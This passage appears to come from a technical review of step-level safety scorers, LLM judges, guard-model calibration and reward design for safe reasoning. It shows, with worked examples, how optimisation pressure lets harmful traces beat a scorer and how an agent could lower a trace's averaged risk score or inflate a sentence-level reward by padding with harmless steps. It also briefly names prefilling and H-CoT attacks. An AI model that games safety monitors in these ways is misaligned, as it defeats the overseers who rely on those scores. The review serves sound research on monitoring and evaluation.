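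In most of the errors, the automatic label recorded a correction where both human annotators saw none. Because these errors go in one direction, they don't cancel out in a larger dataset. The errors also depended on the judge's instructions. Among the 15,336 continuations that hadn't followed the error, the share labelled as ignoring it ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of the prompt. The version with the strictest definition of correction agreed with the human labels on 84% of the continuations people had labelled, compared with 63% for the original prompt.

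Step labels for safety often require similar distinctions, such as the one between a real warning and an empty disclaimer. A judge could therefore agree with people about every whole trace and still misjudge individual steps. Mou and colleagues had three models vote on labels for agents' actions, and a human check confirmed about 90% of the resulting labels. That figure is more relevant here than any figure for whole traces. Rerunning a judge with several reasonable prompts would be a simple way to find labels that depend on the prompt's wording.

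### Longer definitions and consistent labels

Berlin and Swanda try to prevent disagreement by writing much longer definitions, which they call constitutions. The one for harassment has more than 300 lines and lists the required elements of harassment, the order in which to make decisions, rulings on borderline cases and worked examples. It requires two labels, one for whether anyone in the conversation tries to cause harm and one for whether harmful material appears. If a user requests an abusive message and the model refuses, the conversation gets a positive label for intent and a negative one for content.

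When models from different companies label a conversation differently, an AI tool traces the conflict to a section of the relevant document and drafts an amendment, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. Six models then labelled ordinary conversations, once given a paragraph and once given the full document. The table shows how many times per 1,000 conversations four of them disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 about harassment.

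| Model | Intent: paragraph | Intent: constitution | Content: paragraph | Content: constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 | 47.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 | 42.2 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 | 66.2 | 6.8 |

The improvement is large, though the smallest model benefited less. Across all three categories, 93% of the disagreements that remained between GPT-5.4 Nano and Opus when using the constitution were over conversations that only Nano flagged. Nano tended to react to harmful keywords without applying the exceptions that followed, so long definitions help only if the model can follow them.

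Part of the improvement in consistency may come from a narrower category. The constitution excludes hostility towards the AI and fiction without a real target, so the models have fewer conversations to flag and fewer chances to disagree. Because flags are rare, the models can also disagree often about the flagged conversations and still have a low overall rate of disagreement, as Anna and Ben did with unsafe steps.

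Berlin and Swanda also report that amendments raised F1 for harassment from 0.47 to 0.65. That is a real improvement, but 0.65 is still modest for labels on which the leading models almost always agree. The F1 and agreement results may come from different data, so they can't be compared exactly.

A clear rule can also produce wrong labels. Suppose a definition says that messages about a celebrity's public work are never harassment. A user asks for help writing the fiftieth message of the week to an actress about her latest film, and three models all label the request safe. Their labels follow the rule but are wrong for a developer who wants to stop stalking. A longer definition makes labels more accurate only if its rules match the developer's aims.

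Some disagreements remained even with the full documents. Berlin and Swanda examined a sample of the 191 conflicts among three leading models and found that most of the sampled cases were ambiguous. Each model cited a real provision, but they cited different ones, and the choice often depended on how suspiciously the model treated the user. Step labels would often raise this problem, for example when a trace includes the guess that a user "probably just forgot" a password. Step labelling would also require a rule for the hindsight problem, which doesn't arise for whole conversations.

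### Circular validation and how to avoid it

Validation becomes circular when the same model family labels both the data used to train a scorer and the data used to test it. Adak and colleagues, for instance, trained and tested their PRM on GPT-4o's labels, and GLM-5.1 wrote, labelled and audited the training trajectories for *StepGuard*.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 unsafe actions, and the labelling model labels 200 of them as safe because they leak data slowly through permitted tools. A scorer trained on these labels learns to rate such actions as safe. The test labels contain the same mistake, so a scorer that misses all 200 can still achieve a measured recall of 100%, although its true recall is 80%. More training data from the same labeller wouldn't correct this error.

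Jia and Mu found a real example of this outside safety. They trained probes to predict from a model's activations how it would respond to an inserted error. The probes reached 99.9% accuracy with labels from the original keyword rule, but only 75.0% with the judge's labels and the same activations. The rule had partly been labelling the type of error inserted rather than the model's response to it, and the probes had learned to do the same. Because the rule had also labelled the test data, the probes scored almost perfectly despite this flaw.

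A validation that avoids this problem could work as follows:

1. People label individual steps without seeing any model's label. They see the same prefix as the scorer, so neither has the advantage of hindsight.
2. The sample includes steps on which the labelling models agreed as well as steps on which they disagreed, and the researchers record how common each kind is.
3. At least two people label every step, so that human agreement and judge agreement can be compared on the same material.
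4. An adjudicator settles conflicts under the written policy without knowing which labels came from models. This avoids assuming that the people are right, which the 91 cases examined by Berlin and Swanda show would be a mistake.
5. The researchers test the scorer on the settled labels and report misses and false alarms separately for each kind of step.

Language models can make the same mistakes, so checking only the steps on which they disagree can miss many wrong labels. Suppose three models label 100,000 steps, agreeing on 95,000 and splitting on 5,000. Researchers check 300 steps of each kind and find that 3% of the unanimous labels and 40% of the majority labels on split steps are wrong. That implies about 2,850 wrong labels among the unanimous steps and 2,000 among the split steps, so a review limited to disagreements would miss more than half of the errors.

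Having two people check each of 600 steps takes 1,200 judgements plus adjudication, which is feasible for most research teams. The result would still be imprecise for rare dangers. If 300 unanimous steps contained no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, or 950 wrong labels in this example, and all of them could concern the same kind of unsafe step. For agents, researchers can also run the proposed action in a sealed copy of the environment and record whether any data leaves it, which doesn't depend on the opinions of people or models.

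## Calibration: whether a step's score can be read as a probability

Whoever runs a scorer has to use its output to decide, for example, whether to allow an agent's action, ask the user to confirm it, or stop it. This is easier if the scorer is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the steps with a score of 0.9 are unsafe. From here on, a score is the scorer's estimate of the probability that a step is unsafe, which is 1 minus the "probability safe" in the Wi-Fi example.

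### Choosing the event to predict

A score can be read as a probability only if it refers to a particular event, and for safety there are at least three candidates. Suppose a customer asks a pharmacy's AI assistant why her delivery is late, and the assistant opens her full prescription history to find out. Of 100 annotators, 70 call this step unsafe because the delivery record would have been enough, and the other 30 see nothing wrong with it. When researchers let the assistant continue repeatedly from that point, it discloses the history to someone else in 5% of the runs.

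| Event | Correct probability |
|---|---|
| Most annotators call the step unsafe | 1 |
| An annotator picked at random calls the step unsafe | 0.7 |
| The continuation ends in harm | 0.05 |

The training labels determine which of these a scorer learns. If each label comes from a random annotator, the expected cross-entropy loss of a score q is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q),

which is lowest where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), so the best score is 0.7. The loss there is 0.61, compared with 1.39 for a score of 0.99. If the label is the majority view, the second term disappears and the loss is −log q, which keeps falling until q reaches 1.

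Small panels produce an intermediate score. Five random annotators would reach an "unsafe" majority on this step 84% of the time. A scorer trained on many such steps, each labelled by the majority of a different panel of five, would learn to output 0.84, which isn't the probability of any event in the table.

The choice of event matters just as much when testing calibration. On 100 steps like this one, a scorer that always outputs 0.7 looks 30 points too low if the benchmark records the majority view of a large panel, but perfectly calibrated if it records individual votes. A scorer that always outputs 1 looks perfectly calibrated on the majority labels and 30 points too high on the votes. When a single language model has labelled the data, as in HarmThoughts, a score can only be calibrated to the labels that model would give.

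### Three measures and what they miss

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the scores into bins, usually ten of equal width, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of steps that turned out unsafe:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in bin b − share unsafe in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of steps in bin b and N is the total. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) gives the example of a model that is always 100% confident but right only 20% of the time, which has an ECE of 0.8.

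The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score p and the outcome y, which is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for a safe one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well the scores rank steps. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe step scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

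The next table applies all three to invented scorers on 1,000 steps, 100 of them unsafe.

| Scorer | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every step 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Gives every unsafe step 0.45 and every safe step 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Gives 0.70 to 100 steps, 70 of them unsafe, and 0.033 to the other 900, 30 of them unsafe | 0 | 0.05 | 0.83 |

The scorer that always returns the base rate has no calibration error, but it is useless because it gives every step the same score. The scorer with the perfect ranking has the worst ECE and the worst Brier score. A developer who set its cutoff at 0.5 would miss every unsafe step, but one who set it at 0.4 would make no mistakes. Low ECE is therefore of little use unless the scorer also has a good Brier score or AUROC.

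When unsafe steps are rare, ECE can also give little weight to high scores, which are the ones that matter for a safety monitor. Suppose a scorer gives 0.01 to 1,900 steps, of which 19 are unsafe, and 0.9 to 100 steps, of which 20 are unsafe. The 0.9 scores are 70 percentage points too high, but they make up only 5% of the steps, so the ECE is 0.035. Average calibration error (ACE), which gives each occupied bin the same weight, would be 0.35.

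Studies of guard models often calculate ECE from the guard's confidence in its verdict instead of its score for "unsafe", which can hide a consistent bias. Suppose a guard gives a score of 0.8 to 100 steps, of which 70 are unsafe, and 0.2 to another 100, of which 10 are unsafe. The scores overstate the risk by 10 percentage points in both groups, so their ECE is 0.10. But the guard's confidence is 80% for all 200 verdicts, and 160 of them (80%) are correct, so the ECE of its confidence is 0.

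### Mathematical PRMs overestimate success

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, measured the calibration of PRMs in mathematics. They compared each step's score with the probability that a model continuing from that step would reach the correct answer, which they estimated with Monte Carlo labels.

Their main PRM was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and six language models generated the solutions. The MATH500 problems are similar to those in the PRM's training data, while the AIME competition problems from 2024 and 2025 are harder and less similar to that data. The "after" columns show the results after the team applied its remedy.

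| Model writing the solutions | MATH500: ECE before | MATH500: after | AIME: ECE before | AIME: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

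Nearly all of the error came from scores that were too high, which accounted for 0.402 of the 0.414 Brier score for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME. Park and colleagues also write that the PRM overestimates more when weaker models write the solutions. That fits the MATH500 results, but on AIME the weakest model, Llama-3.2-1B, had the lowest error and the two R1 models had the highest. The PRM may find a weak model's mistakes easier to recognise.

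Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of which event the score is meant to predict. A correct first step should get a high score as a step, even if the model can't solve the problem. The PRM also receives no information about which model will continue the solution, and a safety scorer would have the same difficulty.

### The quantile regression remedy

The usual corrections apply one curve to all scores. Temperature scaling, for example, divides the score's log-odds by a constant, which pulls extreme scores towards 0.5. Such a curve gives every raw score of 0.8 the same new value, even if 0.8 is about right for easy problems and far too high for hard ones. Park and colleagues found that temperature scaling and two other standard corrections often worked for weak models that the PRM consistently overrated, but typically failed on AIME.

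Their own method retrains the last layer of the PRM:

1. They sample 500 questions from the MATH training set and have a model write several solutions to each.
2. From every prefix of every solution, the model writes further continuations, and the share that reach the correct answer becomes the target p.
3. They replace the PRM's single output with several, one for each chosen quantile, such as 10%, 50% and 90%.
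4. They train each output r for quantile β with the loss β × max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p).

With β = 0.1, the loss for guessing too high is nine times the loss for guessing too low by the same amount. The output therefore settles at a cautious estimate of success, which the true probability exceeds in about 90% of similar cases. For harm, the cautious estimate would be the 90% quantile, which the true risk exceeds in about 10% of similar cases. Because the new layer takes the PRM's internal state as input, it can correct the same raw score differently on different problems.

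The remedy lowered ECE in all twelve comparisons, but the most impressive result, an ECE of 0.004 for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, is the least informative. That model solves AIME problems in only 0.4% of its attempts, so a scorer that always answered "almost zero" would have a similar ECE. The ACE results are weaker. For Llama-3.1-8B on AIME, ACE fell only from 0.458 to 0.399, so scores in some bins with few examples were still badly wrong.

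ACE rose slightly for Qwen-2.5-7B and R1-Qwen-7B on MATH500, but these increases may not be real. The uncorrected ACE values for MATH500 match the ECE values to four decimal places for all six models, which suggests a copying error.

Park and colleagues also tested whether calibration helps in deciding how many times a model should attempt a problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is log(0.01) / log(1 − p), rounded up. That is 44 attempts for p = 0.1, 7 for p = 0.5 and 1 for p = 0.99. When the uncorrected PRM was used to set the number for MATH500, all six models got about one attempt per problem, out of a possible 64. Llama-3.2-1B then solved 22.8% of the problems, compared with 47.6% when it always made 64 attempts. With the retrained PRM, it made 64% as many attempts as the maximum and solved 46.2%.

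This shows how harmful overconfidence can be, though the test put the uncorrected PRM at a disadvantage by making it score a bare question with no steps. Calibration makes no difference when the only task is picking the best of several solutions, because stretching or shifting all the scores doesn't change their order.

### What a hundred labels can correct

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, report a much cheaper correction. They work for FuturixAI, the company that built the scorer they tested. It is a language model with an added layer that returns a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question, such as whether a step is correct. They ask each question with the options in both orders and average the results, because language models tend to favour options in certain positions. They then apply a correction with two parameters, known as Platt scaling:

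new score = σ(a × logit(old score) + b)

The logit turns a probability into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. The parameter a stretches or compresses the scores, and b shifts them all up or down.

The table gives results for 16,548 labelled steps from ProcessBench. Each probability is the predicted chance that people judge the step correct. The comparison model uses the same language model, but takes its probabilities from next-word predictions.

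| Scorer | Labelled solutions used | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model | 0 | 0.073 | 0.051 | 0.972 |
| Decision model | 100 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.972 |
| Comparison model | 0 | 0.211 | 0.122 | 0.940 |
| Comparison model | 100 | 0.015 | 0.058 | 0.940 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 100 | 0.012 | 0.051 | 0.954 |

The correction nearly eliminates the calibration error and, as expected, leaves AUROC unchanged. With 100 labelled solutions, all three scorers have almost the same ECE, but their Brier scores still differ, so Agnihotri and Kapoor report ECE but don't use it to decide which scorer is better. Each solution has about five labelled steps, so the fit probably used nearly 500 labels rather than 100.

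Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is the PRM that badly overestimated success on AIME. Its error of 0.012 here was measured on different problems and after a correction, so the two results aren't directly comparable. They do suggest that a PRM can be well calibrated for whether a step is correct but poorly calibrated for the final outcome.

Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested whether a correction fitted on mathematics works elsewhere. This test used whole answers, not steps.

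| Type of question | ECE uncorrected | ECE with the mathematics correction | Answers correct when the uncorrected score is above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 0.096 | 0.074 | 94% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.086 | 0.075 | 91% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.118 | 0.088 | 76% |
| Code (MBPP+) | 0.162 | 0.142 | 74% |

The correction helped a little in every area, but the error for code stayed high, and using 100 labelled code answers only reduced it to 0.090. Agnihotri and Kapoor explain that a model reading code without running it can't see the unusual input that will make the code fail. For the comparison model, the mathematics correction made calibration worse in all four areas, so whether the correction transfers depends on which model produces the scores.

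Calibration was also worse on hard problems. On problems that the model being trained mostly failed, the decision model gave answers an average score of 0.28 for "correct", but only 17% were correct. The team had fitted the two parameters on answers of mixed difficulty. Park and colleagues found the same kind of overconfidence on AIME.

A random sample of 100 steps would usually be too small to check calibration for safety. If 1% of an agent's steps are unsafe, a sample of 100 contains one unsafe step on average, and about 37% of such samples contain none. Researchers would have to label extra high-scoring steps, then weight the results so that these steps count only in proportion to their real share.

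### Guard models and the missing measurements

Published calibration errors for guard models vary widely with the input. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured the ECE of guards' confidence in their verdicts. Qwen3Guard-0.6B had an ECE of 0.02 to 0.09 on ordinary prompts and responses, which it was built for, and 0.49 on ATBench, a set of complete agent trajectories.

| Guard on ATBench | F1 | ECE (points) |
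|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 9.8 | 49.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.3 | 38.9 |
| AgentDoG, built for agent trajectories | 71.1 | 33.6 |
| DynaGuard, built for user-written policies | 60.5 | 22.0 |
| UniGuard | 66.4 | 7.9 |
| UniGuard without its calibration training | 66.0 | 26.4 |
| UniGuard with temperature scaling instead | 65.9 | 22.4 |

The text guards' large errors are unsurprising because these guards miss nearly all of the unsafe trajectories. But AgentDoG has the highest F1 in the table, and its confidence is still off by 34 points on average, so a model can classify trajectories well even when its confidence can't be read as a probability.

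To train UniGuard, Pham and colleagues rewrote 1,000 safety cases in up to five formats, including prompts, conversations and agent traces. Part of the training penalises the guard when its confidence on one version of a case differs from the average probability it gives to the right label on the other versions, and it penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. On unfamiliar trajectories, this reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 26.4 to 7.9 points with almost no change in F1. Temperature scaling, tuned on the same synthetic data, reduced the ECE far less.

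Different training can also improve calibration on ordinary text. Most guards learn to predict one word, "safe" or "unsafe". Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, instead trained LLaDA-Guard to estimate how likely the text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe. The difference between the two log-likelihoods is the score's log-odds. Averaged over several benchmarks, LLaDA-Guard's ECE was 0.088, compared with 0.138 for Qwen3Guard, although Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking unsafe texts.

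Those figures don't agree well with those of Pham and colleagues, who found calibration errors of 0.02 to 0.09 for the smallest Qwen3Guard on four of the same benchmarks. The two teams also report different F1 scores for that model on ToxicChat (74.7 and 64.4), so they must have set up their tests differently. This makes calibration errors from different papers hard to compare, even for the same guard.

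Calibration also varies by model family. On BeaverTails, two sizes of Llama Guard 3 still had calibration errors of 0.23 to 0.29 in *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) after training that had substantially reduced them, while Granite Guardian models were fairly well calibrated before that training. Lek and colleagues also cite *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) for evidence that guards become overconfident when users try to trick a model into breaking its rules.

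*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guards for images and text, one that outputs only a label and one that writes out its reasoning first. Temperature scaling lowered the label-only guard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. For the reasoning guard, 99.8% of the scores were practically 0 or 1, probably because the reasoning had already determined the verdict. A developer who allowed only 1% false alarms would keep about a tenth of the reasoning guard's recall, since there are hardly any intermediate scores at which to set a cutoff. Generative PRMs and LLM judges that explain themselves may well behave the same way.

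These guard results concern whole prompts, responses or trajectories, and the step-level results from Park and colleagues and from Agnihotri and Kapoor concern mathematics. None of them shows whether a safety scorer is right 90% of the time when it gives an agent's next action 0.9. The judge that Felicia and colleagues tested on StepShield returns a confidence with every verdict, but they evaluated only the verdicts and list graded confidence as unexplored. Pham and colleagues couldn't measure ECE for GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the companies' interfaces didn't supply the probabilities.

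Researchers could test calibration directly by labelling about 400 steps with scores near 0.9, which is enough to check within 3 points whether 90% of such steps are unsafe. If 1% of steps score in that range, they would need to score about 40,000 randomly sampled steps to find 400, but they can do the scoring automatically. Each of the 400 steps would then need several independent votes to test calibration to annotators' opinions, or repeated continuations to test calibration to harm.

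### Base rates and cutoffs

With a calibrated probability of harm, a developer can calculate a cutoff instead of searching for one. If letting a harmful step through costs H and stopping a harmless one costs I, stopping is the better choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × I, or

p > I / (I + H).

If harm is 50 times as bad as an interruption, the guard should stop any step with a risk of harm above 2%. If harm is only nine times as bad, the cutoff is 10%. These cutoffs apply to the probability of harm, not the share of annotators who object. The pharmacy assistant's step has a 5% risk of harm, so it would go ahead under the 10% cutoff, but a developer who mistakenly used the vote share of 0.7 as the probability would stop it.

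Low cutoffs also produce more false alarms. A scorer that flags 2% of safe steps will flag 64% of safe 50-step traces if its errors are independent. To keep that figure at 5%, it could flag only about one safe step in 1,000. But errors are rarely independent. If the same unusual tool triggers every false alarm, the false alarms may all fall in a few traces. A scorer with a 2% rate per step could flag anywhere from 2% to 100% of safe 50-step traces, so developers have to measure the rate for whole traces separately.

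The next table shows how precision falls as unsafe trajectories become rarer, using three rates, including the 8.1% in StepShield's test set. The first scorer is made up, and the other two have the recall and false alarm rates that Felicia and colleagues measured on their 216 trajectories.

| Share of trajectories that are unsafe | 90% recall, 10% false alarms | GPT-4.1-mini judge: 95.4% and 5.6% | Text patterns: 86.1% and 77.8% |
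|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% of flags right | 94% | 53% |
| 8.1% | 44% | 60% | 8.9% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 1.1% |

If 8.1% of trajectories are unsafe, 1,000 trajectories include 81 unsafe ones, of which the invented scorer flags 73. It also flags 92 of the 919 safe ones, so 73 of its 165 flags (44%) are right. Felicia and colleagues calculate that 60% of the judge's flags would be right, and they treat this as evidence that the judge is useful in practice. But if its results were as weak as on the paired set, only 13% would be right.

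A change in the base rate also makes the scores miscalibrated. On data with equal numbers of safe and unsafe steps, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that the step is unsafe. The prior odds are even, so the factor of 4 comes entirely from the evidence in the step. Where 8.1% of cases are unsafe, the prior odds are 81 to 919, and the same evidence gives a probability of 26%. Where 1% are unsafe, it gives 4%. This calculation assumes that safe and unsafe steps otherwise look the same in both settings, which can easily be false in real use.

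Several safety scorers need to be adjusted for how common unsafe text is in the data they score. The formula that Lek and colleagues use to turn LLaDA-Guard's score into a probability assumes that half of all texts are unsafe. In HarmThoughts, 69% of sentences are harmful, so a scorer calibrated on it would give 0.69, rather than 0.5, to a sentence with no evidence either way.

Weighting the training examples has the same effect as changing the base rate. *SecCodePRM* gives vulnerable steps extra weight so that the PRM doesn't overestimate how safe code is. If the weight is w and a step's true probability of being vulnerable is p, the best score becomes wp / (wp + 1 − p). With a weight of 10, a step with a 5% chance of being vulnerable gets a score of 0.34. The weighting leaves the ideal ranking unchanged and may help the PRM learn, but the scores need correcting before anyone reads them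 as probabilities.

### Combining the steps of a trace

Developers often want one number for a whole trace. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends PRMs beyond mathematics, defines three ways to combine the steps' correctness scores: take the minimum, the average or the last step's score. If the scores measure danger instead, the maximum replaces the minimum. Developers can also multiply together each step's probability of being safe and subtract the product from 1.

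| Trace | Maximum | Mean | 1 − product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps, each scoring 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| 4 steps: three scoring 0.01 and one 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 50 steps: 49 scoring 0.001 and one 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.62 |

As in the Wi-Fi trace, averaging masks a dangerous step. The trace in the last row comes out as the safest of the three by its mean, and an agent could lower its score by adding harmless steps. The maximum avoids this problem but doesn't reflect the build-up of small risks. The product includes every small risk, so it tends to rise with the length of the trace even when no single step stands out.

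SecCodePRM combines step scores in a weighted average that can come close to either their mean or the riskiest step's score. The score for a step is the margin r, the probability of "safe" minus the probability of "vulnerable", which runs from −1 to 1. Each step's weight is proportional to exp(−r/τ), so riskier steps count for more, and a smaller τ strengthens this effect. The four Wi-Fi steps would have margins of 0.94, 0.90, −0.20 and −0.90. Their mean is 0.19, on the safe side of zero. The weighted average is −0.39 with τ = 1 and −0.88 with τ = 0.2, close to the riskiest step's score.

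None of these numbers is automatically a probability, even if the step scores are perfectly calibrated. Suppose many traces have 50 steps, each scored 0.02. If unsafe steps occur independently, 64% of the traces contain at least one, and the product gives the correct risk. But if 2% of the traces are unsafe at every step and the rest are entirely safe, the risk for a trace is 2%, which matches the maximum score. Exactly 2% of the steps are unsafe in both cases, so the step scores are equally well calibrated and we can't tell from them which case applies.

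Disagreement between annotators creates the same kind of dependence. Suppose the pharmacy assistant takes three steps, each of which 70% of annotators would call unsafe. The product implies a 97% chance that a random annotator objects to at least one of them. But if the same 70% object to all three because they hold a stricter view of medical privacy, the chance is still 70%.

When scores predict how the trace will end, multiplying them is a mistake. If ten successive prefixes each have a 20% risk of a harmful ending, the overall risk is still 20%, because all ten scores refer to the same ending. Multiplying the ten 80% chances of a safe ending would wrongly put the risk at 89%. The latest score is the one to use because it is based on the most evidence. When each step is scored on its own, the last score is a poor guide to the whole trace, because a trace that discloses someone's address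 can still end with a polite greeting.

A safer method is to treat the combined number as a raw score and calibrate it again on labelled whole traces. These traces should match real use in length and in the share that are unsafe, because a correction fitted on 10-step traces may not hold for 200-step ones. This requires trace labels as well as step labels, but only one per trace. The developer can then choose the way of combining step scores that gives the best Brier score.

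## Whether a good benchmark score makes a usable reward

A scorer that does well on a benchmark can still fail when developers use it to choose the best of several answers or to train a model.

### Filtering, choosing and training

A scorer that filters or stops output needs an acceptable balance of misses and false alarms at the chosen cutoff. Its ranking of steps well above or below the cutoff makes no difference.

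A scorer that chooses among several answers to one prompt, as AffordRanker did for Adak and colleagues, needs to rank those answers well but doesn't need to be calibrated. A high AUROC on a whole benchmark doesn't guarantee good ranking within each prompt, because most of the pairs AUROC compares come from different prompts. A scorer could reach a high AUROC by recognising dangerous requests, even if it ordered the answers to each request at random.

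Reinforcement learning changes the model, so its outputs soon differ from those the developer tested the scorer on. The score has to remain accurate while training pushes the model towards outputs that score highly. This property is called resistance to optimisation.

Suppose 2% of a model's traces are harmful in a way that earns a higher score than any safe trace, and the scorer judges the rest correctly. The scorer is 98% accurate on these traces, but how much harm gets through depends on how the developer uses the scorer.

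| Use of the scorer | Harmful traces among those accepted, chosen or written |
|---|---|
| Filter each trace | 2% |
| Choose the best of 4 | 8% |
| Choose the best of 16 | 28% |
| Choose the best of 64 | 73% |
| Train until the odds of a harmful trace have doubled ten times | 95% |

### The case for rewarding safe steps

The main argument for rewarding safe reasoning is that a model can learn to give safe answers without reasoning any more safely. *Beyond Safe Answer*, a benchmark used to test *SAVeR²*, scores the reasoning trace and the answer separately. For a 14B DeepSeek model, ordinary reinforcement learning with a single safe-or-unsafe verdict raised the share of safe answers from 85.1% to 99.9%, but the trace score only from 38.4% to 40.9%. With a different training algorithm, the trace score fell to 12.3%. Training with the four separate rewards in *SAVeR²* made 99.8% of answers safe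 and raised the trace score to 76.3%.

Kakkar and colleagues compare the safety of outputs and steps directly, but they found only seven queries for which two models' outputs had different safety ratings. For two of the seven, the output rated safer came with the larger share of harmful steps (62.5% against 41.7% in one case). They conclude that a reward based on outputs can favour the wrong response, and they recommend PRMs that score individual steps.

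Such a reversal can happen, as it did in two of the seven cases, but seven cases are too few to estimate precisely how often. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 4% to 71%. Claude assigned nearly all the step labels. The "safer" outputs weren't safe, because their rating means they complied partially instead of fully.

The ratings are probably the whole-trace labels from *ReasoningShield*, not ratings of final answers. Over the whole dataset they add up to 901.5, which is exactly the total for 785 harmful traces at one point each and 233 partially harmful ones at half a point. If they are whole-trace labels, the comparison is between two ways of labelling a trace.

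### Training on a sentence-level judge

*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) uses a sentence-level judge as part of the reward. They use "deceptive safety alignment" for any case where the trace is safe and the answer is unsafe, or the reverse. The term is too strong for what they measure, because a mismatch doesn't show that the model is trying to deceive anyone.

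Their judge, GPT-oss-safeguard-20B, calls a sentence "safety-aware" only if it recognises that the request is harmful and uses this as a reason to refuse, stop or redirect. Merely mentioning that something is illegal isn't enough. For harmful requests, the reward is

R = ½ × C × (1 − k/N) + ½ × A.

C is a guard model's safety score for the whole trace, and A is its safety score for the answer. N is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the number before the first safety-aware sentence. If no sentence is safety-aware, k equals N and the trace gets no reward.

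A ten-sentence trace with C = 0.8 and A = 0.9 gets a reward of 0.28 + 0.45 = 0.73 if the fourth sentence is the first safety-aware one. The reward would be 0.85 if the model opened with that sentence and 0.45 if it never wrote one. The model could also raise the reward to 0.81 by adding 20 harmless sentences at the end, even though the first safety-aware sentence would come no sooner. The whole output gets one reward, so training doesn't single out the sentence that earned it.

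Zhou and colleagues compared versions of this reward on an 8B DeepSeek model. In the prefilling attack, the attacker forces the model to begin its reasoning with the start of a harmful plan.

| Reward | Attack: traces with a safety-aware sentence | Attack: safe answers | Attack: trace and answer match | Ordinary prompts: traces with a safety-aware sentence | Ordinary prompts: safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
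| Answer only | 57.8% | 99.4% | 70.9% | 71.0% | 98.8% |
| Safety of the whole trace only | 64.2% | 99.4% | 84.4% | 65.4% | 97.4% |
| Early safety-aware sentence only | 71.6% | 93.3% | 81.5% | 71.4% | 87.4% |
| Full reward | 75.1% | 97.4% | 85.3% | 72.8% | 95.4% |

The full reward clearly changes what the model writes under attack, but on ordinary prompts it barely increases the share of traces with a safety-aware sentence. This may be because half of the training examples included attacks. When training included no attacks, 89.0% of traces on ordinary prompts had such a sentence under the full reward, compared with 75.2% under the answer-only reward.

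On ordinary prompts, the model rewarded only for an early safety-aware sentence wrote such sentences about as often as the model rewarded only for its answers, but 12.6% of its answers were unsafe, against 1.2%. Optimising for the sentence may have partly taught the model to write it without acting on it. A less worrying explanation is that this reward did not depend on whether the answer was safe. Safe answers were still more common than before training (79.8%).

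There is little sign that safer reasoning makes answers safer. Across two models and four tests, the full reward led to less safe answers than the answer-only reward in five of eight comparisons, safer answers in two and the same result in one. Against H-CoT, an attack aimed at the model's reasoning, nearly half the answers were still unsafe with either reward.

The mismatch measure can also miss unsafe reasoning, because it counts any trace with at least one safety-aware sentence as safe. In a published example, the trained model's trace includes ways to disrupt an aircraft's navigation system, followed by a decision not to help. The trace counts as safe because of that decision.

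Zhou and colleagues also examined the models' internal states to look for the cause. The states for harmful and harmless requests differed much more just before the answer than just before the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to rewards that cover only answers, but the evidence is weak because they reached the answer stage by making the models skip the reasoning, and they didn't compare models trained with different rewards.

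The ablations in *SAVeR²* also show that the parts of a reward have different effects. GPT-4o grades the trace's safety reasoning, the absence of malicious content, the consistency between trace and answer, and the answer's usefulness. The table shows the effect of removing three of these grades from the training of a 7B model.

| Training | *Beyond Safe Answer*: trace and answer combined | WildJailbreak: attacks resisted |
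|---|---|---|
| All four rewards | 78.0 | 98.4% |
| Without the safety-reasoning reward | 52.1 | 89.6% |
| Without the consistency reward | 47.9 | 93.2% |
| Without the non-maliciousness reward | 46.1 | 66.4% |

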